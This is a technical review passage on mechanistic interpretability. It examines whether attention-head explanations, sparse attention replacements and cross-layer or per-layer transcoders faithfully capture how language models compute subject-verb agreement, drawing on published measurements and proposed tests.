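An explanation of an attention score in one sentence may not apply to another. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined this problem with a tool that displays a head's behaviour over a large amount of text. One head they studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in "1776". The feature pairs they found on individual examples suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the individual explanations had not predicted.

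A head that helps Haiku answer multiple-choice questions is a closer parallel to agreement. Its OV part always copied content from the position the head attended to, but the key-side features in its QK part varied by task. The feature was "correct answer" in multiple-choice questions, while sentiment classification and dialogue involved different features. Luger and colleagues think the head may still have only one function, which is to find content that the model has marked as relevant. Features that pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream became similar after the head's key matrix transformed them.

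An agreement head could work the same way. The features that mark a subject before a prepositional phrase might differ from those that mark one before a relative clause, while the head responds to both in the same way, as markers of the subject. Someone who compared only the feature names would then count two connections where the head has one. To find out, researchers would have to compare the features after applying the head's query and key matrices.

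Template sentences can also make a head's role look simpler than it is. Another Haiku head seemed to attend to the item that did not belong. It was tested on 185 artificial sentences that listed five cities, four of them from the country named at the end. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city. But in ordinary text, many of the examples on which the head was active did not fit this description. Most agreement circuits were found using template sentences, so a head that attends to the subject in all of them may behave differently on other text.

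### Sparse replacements for attention layers

Some researchers replace attention layers, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. A single head can have several functions, and several heads can share a function, so explaining the original heads one at a time may be the wrong approach. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a replacement called Lorsa, which divides each attention layer into simpler units. They report that it finds cleaner versions of known kinds of heads, including heads that continue a repeated sequence.

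The 2025 version of the paper combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered a complete circuit for continuing repeated sequences. The model was too limited to show much else. The paper still had to attribute attention scores to pairs of features, because each Lorsa unit has its own attention pattern. Replacing the attention layers makes the units simpler but doesn't by itself explain which word they attend to.

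The same group has since extended the method to a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. Anyone can generate graphs for this model on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* page, and the graphs contain both transcoder features and Lorsa units. Comparing the graphs for "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets" would show whether the same attention unit carries number in both.

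*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead of the analysis, training GPT-2 further so that it attends to fewer words. The paper traces ten CLT graphs on tasks such as completing a name and finding a later year. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer links between positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. Fewer links would make an agreement circuit easier to read, but the circuit would belong to the retrained model, and the original could still find the subject in another way.

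*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) comes closest to stating connections that don't depend on a particular prompt. It expresses a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features and treats each term as a rule, in which one feature earlier in the text and another at the current position make an output feature more or less likely. A rule for agreement might be that an earlier plural noun promotes a plural verb when a verb comes next. But this rule would promote the wrong verb after "The key to the cabinets". Avoiding that error would require a feature for plural subjects, or a second rule that gives less weight to nouns inside a phrase like "to the cabinets".

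*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for small groups of directions along which a query and key align to produce high attention scores. This doesn't require training a dictionary. The method found such directions in large language models for semantic categories and for binding, which links items that belong together in a text. Agreement would be a natural next case, since a subject and its verb also belong together.

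### Testing for a single agreement connection

Yao and colleagues have come closest to testing whether one connection serves different kinds of sentence, by testing the pythia-1b circuit on other constructions. But they intervened on the attention head's entire output at the last word, regardless of which words it had attended to. The head could therefore matter in every construction and still find the subject differently in each.

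A stricter test would make predictions from one construction and check them in others.

1. Use sentences with a prepositional phrase to find the features and heads that carry number, together with the feature pairs that make those heads attend to the subject.
2. Calculate the fixed weights for these connections and make no further changes to the circuit.
3. In sentences with relative clauses, adverbs and longer distances, check whether the same feature pairs, or pairs that the head treats alike, explain most of the difference between the subject's attention score and the attractor's.
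4. Move the features that mark the subject from the subject to the attractor, but only in the calculation of attention scores. If there is one connection, the verb should now agree with the attractor in every construction, although the number features at both nouns are unchanged.

Some existing results suggest that a single connection would not fully pass. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps only when other words separate the subject from the verb, so simple sentences must rely on another route. Pythia-1b has a second, weaker head in layer 15 that also carries number. A model could still have one main connection with the others as support, and the third step would show how much of the behaviour the main connection explains.

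When both nouns in a sentence have the same number, agreement can't show which one the model treats as the subject, because the verb form is the same either way. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) avoids this problem with a set of 48 sentences. One begins "The flower by the bed is" and can continue with "blooming", which fits the flower, or "made", which fits the bed. The paper studies four attention heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects more often than a simple guess based on position would predict. If the model uses the same attention link for agreement and for working out what the sentence is about, redirecting that link from "flower" to "bed" should make "made" more likely. If the continuation doesn't change, the model probably uses the link only to choose the verb's form.

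## Whether the replacement computes agreement as the original does

A connection between transcoder features could be the same in every sentence and still be absent from the language model, because the transcoders may get from "keys" to "are" by different steps than the model does. Ameisen and colleagues call a match between the two sets of steps mechanistic faithfulness and point out that accurate imitation does not guarantee it. Even a CLT that made no errors on its training text might have learned a different function, and the difference would show only on unfamiliar text. They train the CLT on varied text and make it match the output of every layer, which should reduce this risk, but they still have to check the result.

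### Why published scores cannot be ranked against one another

Papers on circuits report several numbers that seem to answer this question, but each comes from a different procedure.

| Measure | What researchers do | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score | Ablate everything outside a circuit in the original model and see how much of the logit difference survives | 1 |
| Replacement score | Calculate how much of the influence in a graph runs through features and not error nodes | 1 |
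| Reconstruction error | Compare a layer's real output with the dictionary's prediction | 0 |
| KL divergence | Swap dictionaries into the model and compare its next-word probabilities with the original ones | 0 |

A circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B has a faithfulness score close to 1 for agreement, and a CLT graph for one prompt in 18L has a replacement score of 0.61. The two scores measure different quantities, so the higher one does not show that neurons explain more than CLT features. A fair comparison would use the same model and sentences for both, and would ablate everything outside each circuit in the same way.

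A dictionary can do well on reconstruction error and badly on KL divergence, or the reverse. Suppose an MLP layer's output at "cabinet" has a component of 10 for the topic of the text and a component of 1 that favours plural verbs. One dictionary predicts 10 and 0, and another predicts 7 and 1. Only the second keeps the subject's number, even though its squared error is 9 (about 9% of the output's squared length) and the first's is 1 (about 1%).

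Shabalin and Piotrowski found a real case of this kind. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and set the others to zero, then trained a linear map to correct each layer's output. The resulting models had a lower KL divergence than models with transcoders, although their reconstruction error was higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. However, the comparison favours the neurons, because the linear maps were trained partly to reduce KL divergence and the transcoders had no such training.

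A smaller result avoids this problem. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the same researchers trained one transcoder from a random start and another whose encoders started as copies of neuron directions. The second left slightly more variance unexplained (20.9% compared with 19.5%) but had a lower KL divergence (1.16 compared with 1.29). The replacement score can give yet another ranking. When graphs contained 10 to 100 units per token, transcoders from Gemma Scope had higher replacement scores than the most active neurons, even though the neurons had lower KL divergence.

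None of these measures compares the steps themselves, and a replacement can have a low reconstruction error even when its steps differ greatly from the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed this in a case where they knew the right answer. They trained a second layer to imitate an MLP layer from Gemma 3 4B, using the same design and the same number of neurons. The copy left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but 27.4% of the original neurons had no close match in it. A copy with an eighth as many neurons still explained about 85% of the variance but matched fewer than 1% of the original neurons.

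### Why a CLT may skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also risk omitting steps of the original computation, because one feature can write to many layers. In the per-layer graph that Ameisen and colleagues examined for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then features for the city and the country strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph does not show this mutual strengthening. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT has left out part of the computation.

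The sparsity penalty can favour leaving out steps of the original computation. Suppose that, at one token, one MLP layer computes an intermediate result and the next layer uses it to compute a final one. A CLT could represent this with one feature in each layer. It could also use a single feature in the first layer, with one decoder vector that writes the intermediate result and another that writes the final one. The penalty for each feature is proportional to tanh(c · ‖V‖ · f), where f is its activation and ‖V‖ is the joint length of its decoder vectors. If c, all activations and the length of each decoder vector are 1, two separate features incur a penalty of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. The single feature has a joint decoder length of √2, so its penalty is tanh(√2) = 0.89. If both versions reconstruct the two layers equally well, training favours the single feature.

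That feature gives the right output on ordinary text, but its graph is wrong. Removing the intermediate result from the original model would also remove the final one, but the graph shows both coming directly from the same early feature, with no edge between them.

Changing the penalty may not be enough to prevent this. The penalty could use the sum of the decoder vectors' lengths instead of their joint length. In the example, this raises the penalty for the single feature only to tanh(2) = 0.96, still well below 1.52, because tanh levels off. Limiting each feature to a few later layers would prevent long jumps but would still allow two neighbouring steps to merge.

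Merging is harmless when several layers write the same information independently, which is the situation CLTs were designed for. It distorts the circuit when a later layer depends on an earlier layer's output, and a CLT graph can look identical in both cases.

A CLT may also merge fewer steps than the penalty alone would lead us to expect. It can merge two steps only if the result of the second is predictable from what the first layer reads. When that result depends on many combinations of conditions, the CLT may need a separate feature for each, and it has a limited number of features. A per-layer transcoder can also be wrong, since it can learn an intermediate feature that the model does not use. A disagreement between the two graphs therefore does not show which one is wrong.

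The purpose of tracing an agreement circuit is to find out how the model chooses the verb, so the replacement's steps matter even if it gives the right answer on every input, including unusual ones. Two procedures can give the same answer for every sentence and reach it in different ways. Accuracy on unfamiliar sentences would still be good evidence that the replacement computes agreement as the original does, and it may be all that a person needs to predict the model's behaviour.

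Shabalin and Piotrowski report preliminary evidence from two published CLTs, for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the share of each feature's squared decoder length that goes to later layers. This share was mostly above 0.8 for features unlike any single neuron, but around 0.5 for a distinct group of neuron-like features in the late layers. Across layers and models, its correlation with similarity to a neuron ranged from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This evidence is weak, because a neuron writes only to its own layer, so a feature that copies one should also write mostly there. A feature that several layers compute together would not resemble a single neuron even if the CLT represented it correctly.

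### Which steps of agreement a CLT could merge

No published study seems to have tested for merged steps in agreement, so what follows is an inference from how CLTs are built. Number is easy to merge because it has only two values. At "cabinet", once an attention head has brought in the number of "keys", one layer might mark the subject as plural and the next might use that mark to favour "are". A single CLT feature could do both. Steps could also merge at "keys", where one layer might recognise a plural noun and another might mark it as a subject.

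In a graph of the choice between "a" and "an", a CLT could connect the "accountant" features directly to the output and omit the "say 'an'" features between them. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with frozen features would count against such a graph, because most of the effect on the article depended on later MLP layers responding.

A CLT can't skip the attention step from subject to verb. Each feature reads the residual stream at one position and writes to MLP outputs at that same position, so the grammatical number of "keys" can reach "cabinet" only through the model's own attention heads. A layer-3 feature at "cabinet" can't write the subject's number to later layers unless a head in the first few layers has moved it there.

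But the graph could still show the wrong head. If an early head delivers a little of the information about number and a later head delivers most of it, a CLT feature might read the early signal and write its consequences to all the later layers. The graph would then make the early head look important, although the original model depends mostly on the later one. Researchers could check this by ablating each head in the original model.

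### Transcoder features that copy single neurons

Per-layer transcoders avoid long jumps between layers, but their features are not necessarily the units the model itself uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons that the transcoders replace. Many of the features, which they call neuron features, were close copies of single neurons.

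All these models have gated neurons, each with two input vectors, g and u. A strongly active neuron responds mainly to the direction u + g when its activation is positive and to u − g when its activation is negative. The researchers therefore treat each neuron as two units with opposite output vectors. A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same unit.

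Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but are active far more often than other features. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they accounted for 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of the activations. In the 27B model, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%.

Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. The researchers made up to 200 graphs with each of nine transcoders. For six of the nine, the table gives the share of feature nodes that were neuron features when each graph kept the 25 most influential features per token.

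| Model | First third of layers | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11% | 34% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 30% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 54% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 63% | 53% |

In the last third of layers, the share was at least 40% for every transcoder except the one for Llama-3.2-1B, and it stayed above that level when the researchers kept 10 or 100 features per token instead of 25. In most of the Gemma models, it was highest one or two tokens before the end of the prompt.

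If agreement follows the same pattern, some features in a transcoder graph for "The keys to the cabinet" will correspond to individual neurons, especially in the late layers, where the model favours one verb form. That would help explain why neuron circuits for agreement are so small, and it would make these features likely to reflect something in the original model. The features that first detect a plural noun are less certain to do so, because they tend to be in earlier layers, where fewer features correspond to neurons.

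A feature can write the same vector as a neuron and still respond to different inputs. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature is typically active about a third as often as its neuron is among the most active in the layer. The researchers also tested how well a neuron's activation predicts whether its feature is active, using pairs chosen by the similarity of their decoders, regardless of their encoders. The median AUC was 0.977, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but 29% of the pairs scored below 0.7.

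### Training the same transcoder twice

If a feature describes something in the model, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with transcoders that keep the 64 strongest features for each token. With about 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in a second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, of which 10,500 were neuron features. Making the transcoder about 30 times as large little more than doubled the number of features that reappeared.

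The result was different for transcoders with JumpReLU, the activation function that Gemma Scope uses. Of about 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared, but the dictionary contained only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the repeatable features were not neuron features. The researchers do not explain what these features represent. The finding limits their more general claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the model, and a "plural subject" feature could still be real without being a copy of a neuron.

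Some of the instability comes from random initialisation. In the transcoders that keep a fixed number of features, the encoders of features that resemble neurons had moved almost completely away from their starting directions. The encoders of the other features still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to theirs, so part of what they read was set by chance at initialisation. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active features had changed direction considerably, whether or not they resembled neurons.

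### Comparing responses to small changes

Another test asks whether the transcoder reacts to a change in its input as the original layer does. The Jacobian of an MLP layer is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. For a transcoder, it is the sum over active features

J_T(x) = Σ_i v_i · e_iᵀ

where v_i is the decoder vector of feature i and e_i is its encoder vector. Two networks can produce the same output on a prompt but have very different Jacobians, in which case they would react differently if a word changed.

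Shabalin and Piotrowski flattened the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's Jacobian into vectors and calculated their cosine similarity. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3. It was about the same with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the other features. In the late layers, an equal number of the model's most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

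This is the best evidence in the study that most non-neuron features do not follow the layer's computation. Unlike the definition of a neuron feature, the test does not assume that neurons are the right units. For agreement, though, it is limited because it covers only very small changes, and replacing "key" with "keys" is not one. It also averages over every direction in the residual stream, on ordinary web text, while agreement depends on the few directions that represent number. If n is such a direction at the layer's input, a more relevant test would compare J_MLP · n with J_T · n at the subject and at the last word. A transcoder could do well on this comparison even if its overall similarity is low, and the reverse is also possible.

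### Where transcoders still do better

Neurons represent some specific concepts poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they selected the neuron and the transcoder feature in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated each selected unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

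The advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen3-4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once, 2.6% for an ordinary one and 0.6% for neurons. Neurons still did well on a conventional test, which measured only whether a classifier could detect the pair from their activations, so that test can overestimate how specifically a neuron represents a concept.

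Transcoders can also combine several neurons into a clearer feature. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three of the active neurons in layer 22 were related to the answer, but none represented only red. One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted". A transcoder had two features whose strongest examples contained only "red", and a weighted sum of four neurons approximated each feature's decoder, with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations.

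Representing number in English probably requires less of this precision, since one neuron can respond to most plural nouns. Finding the subject may require more, because a feature active only on a plural noun followed by a prepositional phrase would be as specific as many word pairs. A transcoder might represent such a feature even when no single neuron does.

### A check against the greater-than circuit

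Researchers can also test a replacement on a task whose circuit they already partly know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that promote years after the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's CLT had about 590,000 features, of which 79 were active on a typical token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's 59% of the time.

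The researchers made a graph for a prompt with the starting year 1711 and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years. For each feature, they summed its decoder vectors across layers, multiplied the sum by the feature's activation, and calculated how much the result raised or lowered the score of each possible answer.

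The graph led to features for comparing numbers. Several were most active just before the larger numbers in a sequence, and one responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But these features often affected the answers differently than the known neurons did.

| Feature's effect on the answer | What the known circuit would lead one to expect |
|---|---|
| Promotes years above 12, and especially above 60, whatever the starting year | The promoted range should move with the starting year |
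| Promotes years from about 10 to 30, but only for starting years from 6 to 14 | Features should cover broader ranges |
| Promotes low years for starting years below 27 | Years below the starting year should be suppressed |
| Promotes numbers that end in 5 or 0 | The last digit should not matter |

The first feature had the strongest connection to the answer 18, but it would promote 62 even if the war had begun in 1790. A similar feature in an agreement graph would promote "are" after both "key" and "keys". It could have a strong edge on the plural prompt without helping the verb agree, and only a comparison with the singular prompt would show this.

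These differences do not prove that the CLT uses the wrong mechanism. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined results from many. Using more prompts might have removed some irrelevant features. The analysis also includes no interventions, covers only features at the last token, and considers each one in isolation, although several could produce the correct pattern together. Dunefsky and colleagues found a cleaner set of features for the same task with per-layer transcoders, but they too selected features across 100 prompts, so the comparison does not show that the cross-layer design is at fault.

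Shabalin and Piotrowski did use interventions in their comparison, which concerned addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in that model to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing those neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Removing those features' contributions reduced accuracy to 30.6%, so the transcoder had captured most of the mechanism.

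Of the 87 features, 63 had decoders that closely matched neurons. Removing only these 63 reduced accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The researchers regard the 24 as artefacts of training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy much more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 seem to contribute at least when the 63 are missing. A feature may therefore be part of the circuit even if removing it alone has no effect.

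Researchers could do a similar check with the neuron circuit for agreement in pythia-1b. They could train transcoders on that model and see whether the resulting graph contains counterparts of the ten plural detectors, the main attention head and the neurons that oppose the correct verb. The circuit is itself incomplete, so a feature without a counterpart in it would not necessarily be a mistake.

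### What interventions in the original model can establish

If increasing a "plural subject" feature makes the original model write "are" instead of "is", then the direction the feature writes affects the verb, regardless of how the transcoder arrived at the feature. This is the strongest reason to test a graph by intervention, and it applies equally to the features for "a" and "an".

The experiment does not show that the feature is one of the model's own units. A feature that points partly along the model's number direction and partly in an arbitrary direction could also change the verb if amplified enough. Yao and colleagues compared one direction in an attention head with the rest of the head's output, which is a useful control. Researchers could make the same comparison for a transcoder feature at normal strength and repeat it with features from a second training run.

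Interventions are also less informative about long routes through the model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the local replacement model and made the same changes in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew with each further layer. The effects diverged gradually in direction, but their size could become completely wrong, possibly because the local replacement model does not recalculate its normalisation factors.

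Larger CLTs did worse on this test, slightly for direction and more clearly for size, even though they had better replacement and graph completeness scores. For agreement, a graph should therefore predict the link between neighbouring features at the last word better than the whole route from an early plural-noun feature at "keys" to the verb.

Constrained patching can also conceal a skipped step, because it imposes precomputed MLP outputs on the original model. Suppose a CLT feature in layer 14 wrongly writes directly to the output of layer 15. If the patched range includes both layers, the experiment inserts the layer-15 result itself. The verb may then change as the graph predicts, which would seem to confirm the direct write even though the original layer 15 would not have produced that result.

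A better test would change the subject's number in the input to layer 14 while holding that layer's MLP output at its original value. If layer 15 still produces its usual signal for a plural verb, it reads the number directly, and the CLT's direct connection between them is correct. If the signal disappears, layer 15 depends on an intermediate result from layer 14 that the graph omits.
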